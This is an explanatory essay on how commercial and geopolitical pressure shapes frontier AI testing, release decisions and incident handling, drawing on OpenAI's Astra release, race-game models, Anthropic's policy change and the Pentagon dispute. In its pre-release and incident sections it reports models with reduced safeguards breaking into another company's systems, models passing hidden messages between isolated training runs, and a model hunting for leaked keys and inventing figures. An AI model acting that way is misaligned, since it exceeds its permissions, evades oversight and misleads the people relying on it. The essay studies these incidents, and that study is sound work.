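# How commercial and strategic pressure affects AI safety evaluation and the handling of incidents

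## How AI developers test models, decide on release and respond to incidents

AI safety evaluation means testing an AI model for dangerous abilities or unwanted behaviour and judging from the results whether people may use it. The companies that build the models do most of it themselves. Frontier developers (companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train models at or near the highest current level of capability) choose their own tests, set most of their own pass marks and decide when to release a model. They also handle their own incidents, meaning cases where a model causes harm or acts outside its permitted bounds during testing or use.

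Commercial pressure is the effect on a company's decisions of what it stands to gain by releasing a model sooner or more cheaply, and to lose by delay. Customers may go to a rival that releases first, and expensive computers sit idle during a pause. Strategic pressure comes from rivalry between states, or from a government's military and security aims, and also pushes a developer to move fast or relax limits. For instance, a defence ministry might want a model with fewer restrictions than the public version.

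GPT-6 Astra is a convenient example of the process because OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published a good deal about the weeks before it released the model on 3 September 2026.

### From training to internal use

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, an outline from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Research includes training, in which the model first learns from a large body of text and other data. It then goes through reinforcement learning, where it attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Some tasks involve running code or using other software, so a model can already act on real computers during training.

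In internal deployment, a company's own staff use a model before customers do, for example to write code. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company added two steps at this stage for Astra: the model had to pass tests of its behaviour before staff could use it, and access was initially restricted.

### What a capability threshold does

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards, and who decides. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research.

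In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at scale, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

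OpenAI must guard a model rated High against theft during development and have protections against misuse in place before selling it. For a model rated Critical, the April 2025 text requires the company to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI writes that standard, so it has a large say in how long a halt lasts. When Astra neared the Critical threshold in August 2026, the company slowed the work and held back its largest planned training run, but continued smaller runs under stricter controls.

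The thresholds cover only catastrophic harm. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. Other policies cover lesser harms, such as a chatbot giving one user bad medical advice.

### Testing, inside and outside the company

Every model covered by OpenAI's framework goes through automated tests. The company sets a score for each test in advance, and a model that reaches it may have crossed a threshold. Slower studies can follow, where experts try to misuse the model or laboratories measure how much it helps people with real work. OpenAI aims to test for dangerous abilities using a version of the model that rarely refuses, since an attacker might get around refusals. It treats any result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

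Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can produce working attacks on 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. OpenAI suspected that the score was inflated. In one task, Astra had failed to exploit the assigned flaw and had broken in through a different one that it remembered. The company therefore tested it on 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unreported flaws. OpenAI's experts then had it attack a browser and an operating system, supervising for safety but giving no hints. Astra took 29 hours to produce its first successful attack on the browser, but the copy it attacked turned out to lack some of the official release's protections. Adapting the attack to that release took another 12 hours.

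On 7 August, before it had all of this evidence, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra and would slow the model's development, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that the model met the Critical threshold. OpenAI released Astra two days later, so meeting the threshold delayed the release but did not block it.

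Outside organisations also tested Astra before release. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested Astra's knowledge of biology. The security firm Irregular gave it 226 hacking challenges, of which Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, a less alarming result than OpenAI's own experts reported. A company looking for reasons to place the model below the threshold could have cited Irregular's result, but OpenAI relied on the more alarming evidence.

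Such outside testing depends on the developer's invitation. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI brings in independent evaluators to test a model's abilities if it thinks a release warrants deeper testing, and only when this is "available and feasible". In November 2026 the company began a pilot that goes further. Assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce work on site, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

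### The release decision

Three bodies at OpenAI share power over a release. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders from different departments, receives separate reports on the model's capabilities and its safeguards. It may recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones. It sends its recommendation to OpenAI Leadership, which the framework defines as the chief executive or a person the chief executive names. Leadership makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. The board of directors' Safety and Security Committee oversees the process and can demand reports, and the board may reverse a decision.

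The advisory group cannot stop a release by itself, because leadership can decide without it (the framework states that the group has no power to "filibuster"). Leadership also appoints its members and chair for one-year terms, which limits the group's independence. The board's power to reverse decisions is the only formal check on the chief executive in this scheme, and the board has to choose to use it.

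For Astra, the advisory group made its recommendation, and leadership judged the safeguards sufficient for a public launch. At first, only a small group of testers had access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities.

On the day of release, the developer publishes a system card, which reports what it tested, what it found and which safeguards it applied. OpenAI may redact or summarise material to protect safety or its intellectual property, and Astra's card contains only a public summary of the internal safeguards report. Cards can still include unfavourable findings. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a digest of the card, disclosed that Astra's written reasoning had become harder to monitor for misbehaviour than its predecessor's. Cards also change after publication. On 9 September OpenAI expanded its account of the limits of its behaviour tests, adding that an absence of observed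 failures does not establish reliability in other settings. On 22 September, when customers had been using the model for almost three weeks, it corrected health scores that had come from a misconfigured test.

Evaluation continues while a model is in use. Automated monitors read Astra's reasoning and actions while it works with tools, and stop activity that looks unauthorised. This monitoring adds to computing costs, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the similar system the company runs internally needs extra computing equal to roughly 20 per cent of the computing being monitored.

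### Which parts are voluntary

Much of the process is company policy, which the company can change. At OpenAI, the advisory group reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework, and leadership decides on them, just as it does on releases. One clause allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm the facts, judge that overall risk will not meaningfully rise, announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

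OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. Its threshold for severe harm is much lower than the Preparedness Framework's, at more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage from a single incident. It also commits the company to report certain incidents to the authorities. OpenAI still uses the Preparedness Framework for the gravest risks, including where its practice goes beyond the law.

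The United States still had no national rules of this kind in September 2026, when OpenAI called on Congress to make safety requirements mandatory and proposed a voluntary effort among the leading laboratories in the meantime. An official told Axios that OpenAI's notice to the White House about Astra's delay was also voluntary.

### Harm before release

Testing an AI model can cause harm even before the model is released. To find out the worst a model can do, testers remove its refusals, give it tools and assign it attacks to carry out, so the most dangerous version of a model may be one that no customer ever sees. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a 2026 incident in which, during an internal hacking test, OpenAI models with reduced safeguards broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

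Training carries similar risks. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes models that used an internal software store as a message board, passing requests and answers between training exercises that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. Another model failed to find earnings figures and made them up, after searching public code for other people's leaked access keys and trying to use disposable email addresses.

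A framework that applies its main checks just before release will miss such events. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, these would be safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI calls that standard an aspiration for now.

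### The stages of handling an incident

The handling of an incident runs through six stages, which often overlap. The first five broadly follow the procedure in the Frontier Governance Framework.

1. Detection. An automated monitor, an employee, a user, a regulator or a journalist notices something. Staff judge whether it counts as an incident and how severe it is.
2. Containment. Staff stop the activity or cut off the model's access. Under the monitoring rules of August 2026, OpenAI's teams should pause a run after a top-priority alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.
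3. Diagnosis. Investigators establish the cause, the extent and the damage.
4. Repair. Engineers change the model, its training or its surroundings so that the event does not recur.
5. Disclosure. The company reports to the authorities where the law requires it, and may tell the public.
6. Resumption. The company restarts the work that it had stopped.

AI developers have long decided for themselves whether to disclose incidents to the public, and largely still do. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six incidents, the earliest from October 2025. Fried and Sabin reported that the company also adopted disclosure targets of six business days for cases ready to publish, twelve for those that need a minor investigation, and longer for complex ones. Any employee may flag a case and can take it to senior leadership if their superiors decide against disclosure. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's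 alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that there is no industry-wide framework with explicit standards for disclosure.

OpenAI's published procedure has no separate step for resuming paused work, although delay is most expensive at that stage. After the Hugging Face intrusion, the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. It then reviewed each stopped job to decide which could safely restart. The company said the new security standards brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

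### Where pressure can act

Pressure can first affect how much a developer tests. Every covered model gets automated tests, which are quick, but the company largely decides whether to add slower testing by experts and outside laboratories. OpenAI said it relied on automated tests in 2025 because it was releasing models more often. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had limited time to test Astra and could not complete its tests of how well monitors would catch the model during long tasks with tools. Commercial pressure may not have been the reason, but reluctance to move a launch date would also limit testing time.

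Pressure can also affect how people interpret test results. One of Astra's biology tests had a cut-off of 80 per cent, the level of expert consensus, above which a model looks dangerous. Astra scored 63 per cent, but it had refused many of the questions. When OpenAI counted each refusal as a correct answer, because the model might still have had the knowledge, the score rose to 90 per cent. Whether Astra exceeded the cut-off therefore depended on how OpenAI counted refusals, and here it chose the cautious method. For several newer biology tests, OpenAI conceded that any cut-off was hard to set. It chose provisional ones after internal discussion and, among other things, a survey of 14 outside experts. The final decision on whether a model has reached a threshold is in any case a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, which leaves room for either caution or optimism.

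Developers also have to decide how thoroughly to repair a fault. In the case of the models that used a software store as a message board, engineers could stop the messages in an afternoon by blocking access to the store. But that would not change whatever in training had led the models to seek help from one another, and finding it could take weeks, with the training run paused. In its governance framework, OpenAI commits to addressing root causes once an investigation is complete, but says only that it "may" conduct a written review of the lessons "if needed". The developer judges whether a repair is thorough enough while paying for each extra day of the pause.

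## Why competition can lower the level of safety a company chooses

Competition can lower safety even at a company whose staff and leaders want their models to be safe. The argument for this has four premises.

A developer that wants a safer model has to test more and accept limits on what it builds. Testing takes time and money that could go towards releasing a more capable model sooner. An early leader can win customers who later find it hard to switch, and can secure scarce chips, data and staff. Part of the harm from an unsafe model falls on people who neither built nor bought it, so the developer doesn't bear all of it. A company also can't make its rivals test more, so if it spends an extra month on testing, a rival can use that month to overtake it.

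*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), which all three wrote at OpenAI, describes how these incentives combine. When one company speeds up by spending less on safety, its expected position in the race improves and its rivals' positions worsen, which gives them a reason to cut their own safety spending. This can continue until winning is barely worth the risk. By then the companies are in about the same positions as if none had made cuts, but their products are more dangerous.

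The least secure premise is that companies benefit from being first. Askell and colleagues concede that a late entrant can copy the leader's research and wait to see how the market and the rules develop, and that these advantages may often outweigh those of going first. They also doubt that AI development has an end point. Companies may instead compete indefinitely to stay ahead, which still rewards speed when the gap between them is small.

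### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, turns the argument into a mathematical model in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions lower it, and the team with the highest score wins.

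The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival wins safely gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum µ determines how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. When µ is small, the teams are so close in capability that a small cut in safety can decide the race.

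In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *s* on average and letting a rival win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), a difference of *se*, so the team gains ε*se*/µ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and its win is now less safe, which costs it ε/*n*. The gain and the cost balance at

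*s* = µ/(*en*),

or at complete safety if µ is at least *en*. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing its own choice alone.

More teams or more enmity therefore mean less safety. With two teams, *e* = 0.4 and µ = 0.4, each team chooses *s* = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, *s* falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent. If enmity between two teams falls to 0.2, both choose complete safety.

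Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams with more information. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the biggest risks, because they are unlikely to win otherwise. If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the strongest always wins, but the size of its lead determines how safe it can be and still win. The table shows the results of their formulas at an enmity of 0.4.

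| Chance of disaster when each team knows | 2 teams, µ = 0.4 | 5 teams, µ = 0.4 | 2 teams, µ = 4 | 5 teams, µ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no one's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| only its own capability | 81% | 87% | 4% | 2% |
| everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 10% | 22% |

In every column, the danger is lowest when teams don't know any team's capability, including their own, a result that surprised the three researchers. Adding teams usually raises the danger or leaves it unchanged. It lowers the danger when teams know only their own capability and µ is large, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took risks.

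Later models let firms adjust their speed over time. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes work by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. The firms race perpetually if the risk is low, but not if it is high. Secrecy does harm in this model because hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace, whereas ignorance helps in the 2013 model. The difference is probably because the teams in the 2013 model choose their safety level only once. Firms that slow down on condition that their rivals do the same need to see what those rivals are doing.

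People behave somewhat as these models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose unsafe development more often when they were losing a simplified race, and they also reacted to their opponent's previous move. Risk appetite alone could not explain these choices. The experiment supports the claim about incentives, but a laboratory game can't measure how strongly those incentives affect a company with customers, lawyers and regulators.

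### Two firms deciding how long to test

A smaller example shows when a firm gains by cutting tests. Two equally capable firms each choose between full and brief testing. As before, winning safely is worth 1, a rival's safe win is worth 1 − *e*, and a disaster is worth 0 to both. If both firms make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If they choose differently, the firm that tests briefly always wins. A briefly tested model causes a disaster with probability *p*, while a fully tested model is safe.

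Suppose *p* is 0.1 and *e* is 0.4, so that a rival's safe win is worth 0.6. If both firms test fully, each expects the average of 1 and 0.6, which is 0.80. If only one cuts its tests short, that firm wins and expects 0.90, while its rival expects 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. If both cut their tests short, each expects 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.72.

| Tests by firm A and firm B | Payoffs to A and B if *p* = 0.1 | Payoffs to A and B if *p* = 0.3 |
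|---|---|---|
| Full, full | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.80, 0.80 |
| Brief, full | 0.90, 0.54 | 0.70, 0.42 |
| Brief, brief | 0.72, 0.72 | 0.56, 0.56 |

When *p* is 0.1, a firm does better by testing briefly, whether its rival tests fully or briefly. It gets 0.90 instead of 0.80 if the rival tests fully, and 0.72 instead of 0.54 if the rival tests briefly. Both firms therefore test briefly and get 0.72 each, although each would get 0.80 if both tested fully. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

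When *p* is 0.3, a firm that cuts its testing short while its rival tests fully gets a payoff of only 0.70, so two firms that both test fully have no reason to change. Brief testing by both is also stable, because a firm that switched to full testing alone would lose the race and still face the same chance of disaster from its rival's model. Its payoff would fall from 0.56 to 0.42. Each firm will therefore test fully if it trusts the other to do the same. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts.

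Now suppose a firm believes that *p* is 0.1 when it is really 0.3. It cuts its tests, expecting its payoff to rise from 0.80 to 0.90, but the payoff falls to 0.70. If both firms make this mistake, each ends up with 0.56. Askell and colleagues noted that a company may unintentionally under-invest in safety in this way because it fails to foresee the consequences. The mistake is also hard to correct, because the firm has cut the safety tests it would use to find out that *p* is 0.3.

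The payoffs so far count only the firms' own gains and losses. With *e* at 0.4, a firm whose rival tests fully gains by cutting its own testing short whenever *p* is below 0.2. At *p* = 0.19, it would accept a 19 per cent chance of disaster to raise its own payoff from 0.80 to 0.81. People outside the two firms would bear much of that risk and get little of the gain. A company also can't pay out more than it owns, so it may give too little weight to the largest disasters.

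### When companies can cooperate

Askell and colleagues identified five conditions that make cooperation more likely, and each corresponds to part of this game:

- **High trust.** Each company thinks the other will probably cooperate.
- **Shared upside.** Both gain a lot if both are careful (the 0.80).
- **Low exposure.** A careful company loses little if its rival cheats (the 0.54 or 0.42).
- **Low advantage.** Cheating on a careful rival gains little (the 0.90 or 0.70).
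- **Shared downside.** Both do badly if both are careless (the 0.72 or 0.56).

Raising *p* from 0.1 to 0.3 helps with two of these, because it reduces the advantage of cheating and lowers the payoff from mutual carelessness. But it also increases exposure, because a careful firm now gets 0.42 when its rival cheats. In the *p* = 0.3 game, a firm should therefore test fully only if it thinks its rival is more than about 58 per cent likely to do the same. Otherwise it does better by testing briefly, even if it understands the danger.

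One-off games like this one probably make cooperation look harder than it is. Real companies interact repeatedly, so they can build trust, and if a rival cheats, they can punish it by cutting their own tests in the next round. Companies can also try to reduce enmity. In 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any other safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as able as people across most work) before OpenAI did. A company that really felt that way about its rival would have an *e* close to zero and almost no reason to cut its tests.

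### How customers, courts and reputation reward safety

The main objection to the race argument is that unsafe products cost their makers money. Customers pay less for products they consider dangerous, injured people sue, and a scandal can damage a company's reputation or lead to stricter regulation. Askell and colleagues asked why drug companies, which also profit from speed, don't race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible answer was that regulation, liability and market pressure already make drug companies bear more of the cost of their failures.

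*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) builds this objection into a race model by giving unsafe teams some chance of exposure, after which nobody adopts their products. To add the same idea to the two-firm game, suppose *p* is 0.1 and customers may discover in time that a firm cut its tests short. If they do, they all buy from its careful rival, and the exposed firm gets 0.6. When the chance of discovery is above one in three, a firm whose rival tests fully no longer gains by cutting its own tests short.

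Customers probably couldn't discover the problem that often. Most buyers can't judge how safe a complex model is, and even the developer may not know. Buyers can wait to see what goes wrong after release, but some failures are irreversible. Liability works poorly when the harm is spread thinly over many people, or when it is too large for a company or its insurer to pay for. Customers, courts and reputation therefore protect better against frequent, visible faults that hurt paying users than against rare catastrophes, which are the harms that OpenAI's capability thresholds cover.

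*Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the view that racing is a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that racing is not in a racer's own interest because it increases risks that the racer also faces, may bring smaller benefits than people think, and makes opponents more likely to race. In the two-firm game, this roughly means that *p* is above 0.2 or that the prize is worth less than 1. If the paper is right, some of the danger comes from mistaken beliefs, and better evidence about *p* would help.

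Companies also care about more than profit. To study a worst case, Askell and colleagues assumed that companies seek only profit, but said they did not find this plausible. They warned that the assumption can become self-fulfilling if companies come to believe it about one another.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Two leading developers have safety policies that take their rivals' conduct into account. OpenAI's April 2025 clause lets it relax its requirements after a rival's poorly protected release. OpenAI reasons that such a release could raise the risk to the world so much that its own safeguards would do less to reduce it. If criminals can already get a dangerous capability elsewhere, withholding it protects fewer people.

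OpenAI promises to stay more protective than the rival to avoid a race to the bottom. This makes each cut smaller, but if the rival made further cuts, OpenAI would have grounds to follow. The condition that overall risk must not meaningfully rise also becomes easier to meet as the rival adds risk. Even if OpenAI does not invoke the clause, its Safety Advisory Group considers the risk from other companies' models when judging whether safeguards are sufficient. The clause may change, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising the framework.

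Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, made a larger change. In its original policy of September 2023, it committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied it would pause if they did not. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 24 February, dropped that commitment. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

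Anthropic called this a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. Futurism reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

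Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons other than competition when it announced the new policy. It said its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic added that the political climate had turned against regulation and that no company could meet some of the strictest security standards alone. The problems with tests and security standards would have existed even without rivals, so competition explains only part of the change.

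The old commitment was also less firm than it sounded. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, a footnote had always allowed Anthropic to loosen its rules in response to a rival's behaviour. At first this applied only in an "extreme emergency", but the policy's second version broadened it to cover any rival about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. The old policy therefore started from strict safeguards that Anthropic could relax if others were lax, while the new one starts from weaker safeguards and adds stronger ones if others adopt them or if Anthropic has a clear lead.

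Anthropic promises that if it is clearly ahead in developing a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, but only while it believes its lead is significant. The strongest team in the 2013 model behaves the same way when everyone's capability is known. Anthropic also promises that if all the relevant competitors can make strong safety cases, it will delay until it can match them. This second promise resembles the careful choice in a stag hunt. It depends on knowing what the competitors are doing, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack that information.

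The new policy did not weaken Anthropic's existing safeguards. The company said it had been able to introduce its current protections against chemical and biological misuse on its own and at reasonable cost. It dropped promises about future safeguards that might be very expensive or impossible for one company to introduce alone. The race argument predicts the most pressure on safeguards of this kind.

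Williams and Freund described Anthropic's argument that its old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. They thought it better for Anthropic to be honest about its limits than to retain a commitment it would not follow, but they worried that other companies would use the policy change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely believed it had broken its word, and that some now gave no weight to any developer's safety commitments. If rivals also stop trusting these commitments, each will be less willing to be careful in return for another's promise to do the same.

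Neither company has treated slowing down alone as impossible, since both held back some training in 2026.

### Pressure from investors

Investors also add pressure, which grew when Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share*, reported that the price was above the expected range and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. The offering and a private share sale raised about $119.5 billion before expenses, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). OpenAI had not listed its shares by early December, but a listing remained possible.

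Primack (2026), in *Anthropic files for its IPO*, wrote that the big AI companies need more investment because their revenue, though massive, isn't keeping up with their spending. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus, found that Anthropic itself had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year and $131 billion on hand. But the company had also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing. With commitments of that size, a delayed model could mean months of lost sales while the company still had to pay for computing.

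Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must legally balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose, the responsible development of AI. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this could lead some investors to value the shares less. Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) reported that the prospectus warned investors the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz thought the prospectus still played down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. By his reading, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it achieved AI that helps build better AI, and that most of its proposals for slowing development would have to apply to the whole industry.

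The founders keep control of Anthropic through a special class of share, so outside shareholders can't easily force them to release a model early. But shareholders can still sell, and a lower share price would make it more expensive for the company to raise the money its computing commitments may require.

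## Pressure from rivalry between states

A rival company can take a developer's customers, but a government can cancel its own contracts with the developer, order other customers to stop buying from it, or use emergency powers to force it to supply the government. A government can do this because it buys AI models, regulates the companies that make them, and competes with other governments for military and economic power. Officials can also describe a delay for testing as a danger to the country, not just a cost to one firm.

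In 2026, the United States government punished one developer for limiting what the military could do with its models, but it also asked the leading developers to let officials test new models before release.

### The argument that China would take the lead

A common argument against slowing down is that if American companies do so, China will lead. It has four premises:

1. China is close behind.
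2. China would not slow down if the United States did.
3. A Chinese lead would be worse than the added risk of moving fast.
4. Slowing down would cost a meaningful share of the American lead.

American labs and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would let China take the lead in AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are closing the gap and spreading advanced abilities beyond the control of any company or government. If these models do spread such abilities, American restraint would not keep a dangerous ability out of the world, and Americans might have less time to prepare before others had it.

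More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the petition "Pacing the Frontier", which urged the US government to back an international framework that could slow AI development. They believed no lab could slow down alone, and saw this as a reason for an international agreement. One signatory, the OpenAI research scientist Alex Zhao, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

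The two sides disagree about whether a delay would cause more expected harm than it prevents. Suppose a delay raises the chance of a Chinese lead by *q* and lowers the chance of a catastrophe by *r*. If a Chinese lead would do harm *D* and a catastrophe would do harm *L*, moving fast is better only when *qD* is greater than *rL*. For example, if a catastrophe would be twice as bad as a Chinese lead, a delay that raises the chance of a Chinese lead by two percentage points is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe by more than one point.

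The size of *q* depends partly on how close China is to the United States in AI capability. In late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese, and they were some months behind the strongest American models. That supports the first premise, but there is little public evidence on the exact size of the gap. Comparisons of released models also leave out unreleased ones. For example, in April 2026 Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, had found security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades.

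There is even less evidence on whether China would slow down. If *Against racing to AGI* is right that racing makes opponents more likely to race, China's speed is partly a response to America's. A country that would exploit a one-sided pause might also accept a mutual one that it could verify, which weakens the premise that China would not slow down. In June, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause.

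The third premise is partly a value judgement. The strongest argument for it is that a hostile state that got a model like Mythos first could hack systems before anyone had repaired them. The arguments against it are that a catastrophe caused by an American model could also harm other countries, and that developers cannot yet say how much risk a given delay removes.

The fourth premise depends on what a company delays. If the American lead were six months, OpenAI's two-week pause after the Hugging Face intrusion would have shortened it by about 8 per cent, and probably by less because other research continued. Delaying a public release shortens a national lead even less, because the company can continue its research and the government can use the model in the meantime. The China argument is therefore stronger against long pauses in training than against a few more weeks of testing before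 release.

It is hard to show that the argument has changed a particular company's safety decision. OpenAI slowed its work on Astra despite the rivalry with China. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, did not mention China when he said that how long such slowdowns last would depend on market pressures and on how hard it is for companies to verify internally that a model pursues the goals they intended.

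### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is much better documented because it went to court. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive hacking and analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

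In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible in surveillance. His claim about reliability was a safety judgement based on the company's training and testing of its models.

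On 24 February 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to comply. The threats implied that Anthropic was both essential and a danger to national security.

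Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do business with it, even on unrelated work. The formal supply chain risk designation of 3 March was the first applied to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

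The Pentagon's reasons came mainly from a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also objected that the company wanted to restrict the Pentagon beyond what the law required, had become hostile in the press, and had questioned a contractor's use of Claude during an operation. Thayer (2026) made a broader argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argued that a supplier creates uncertainty for the military if it keeps control over lawful uses of technology that missions depend on.

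Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because Hegseth had acted under two laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for the company. She found that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it, and that the Pentagon could test each new version before using it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about a possible contract, saying "we are very close here". Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make a public example of a critic.

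On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under the other law. The majority answered Anthropic's point about access by noting that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon could not keep using old versions forever. It concluded that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The court also noted that Claude had refused tasks from government users more than once (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). One known case involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version. Lin found no sign that the agency was dissatisfied with how Anthropic had resolved it.

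| | San Francisco, August | Washington, September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a defence procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| What counts as a risk | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
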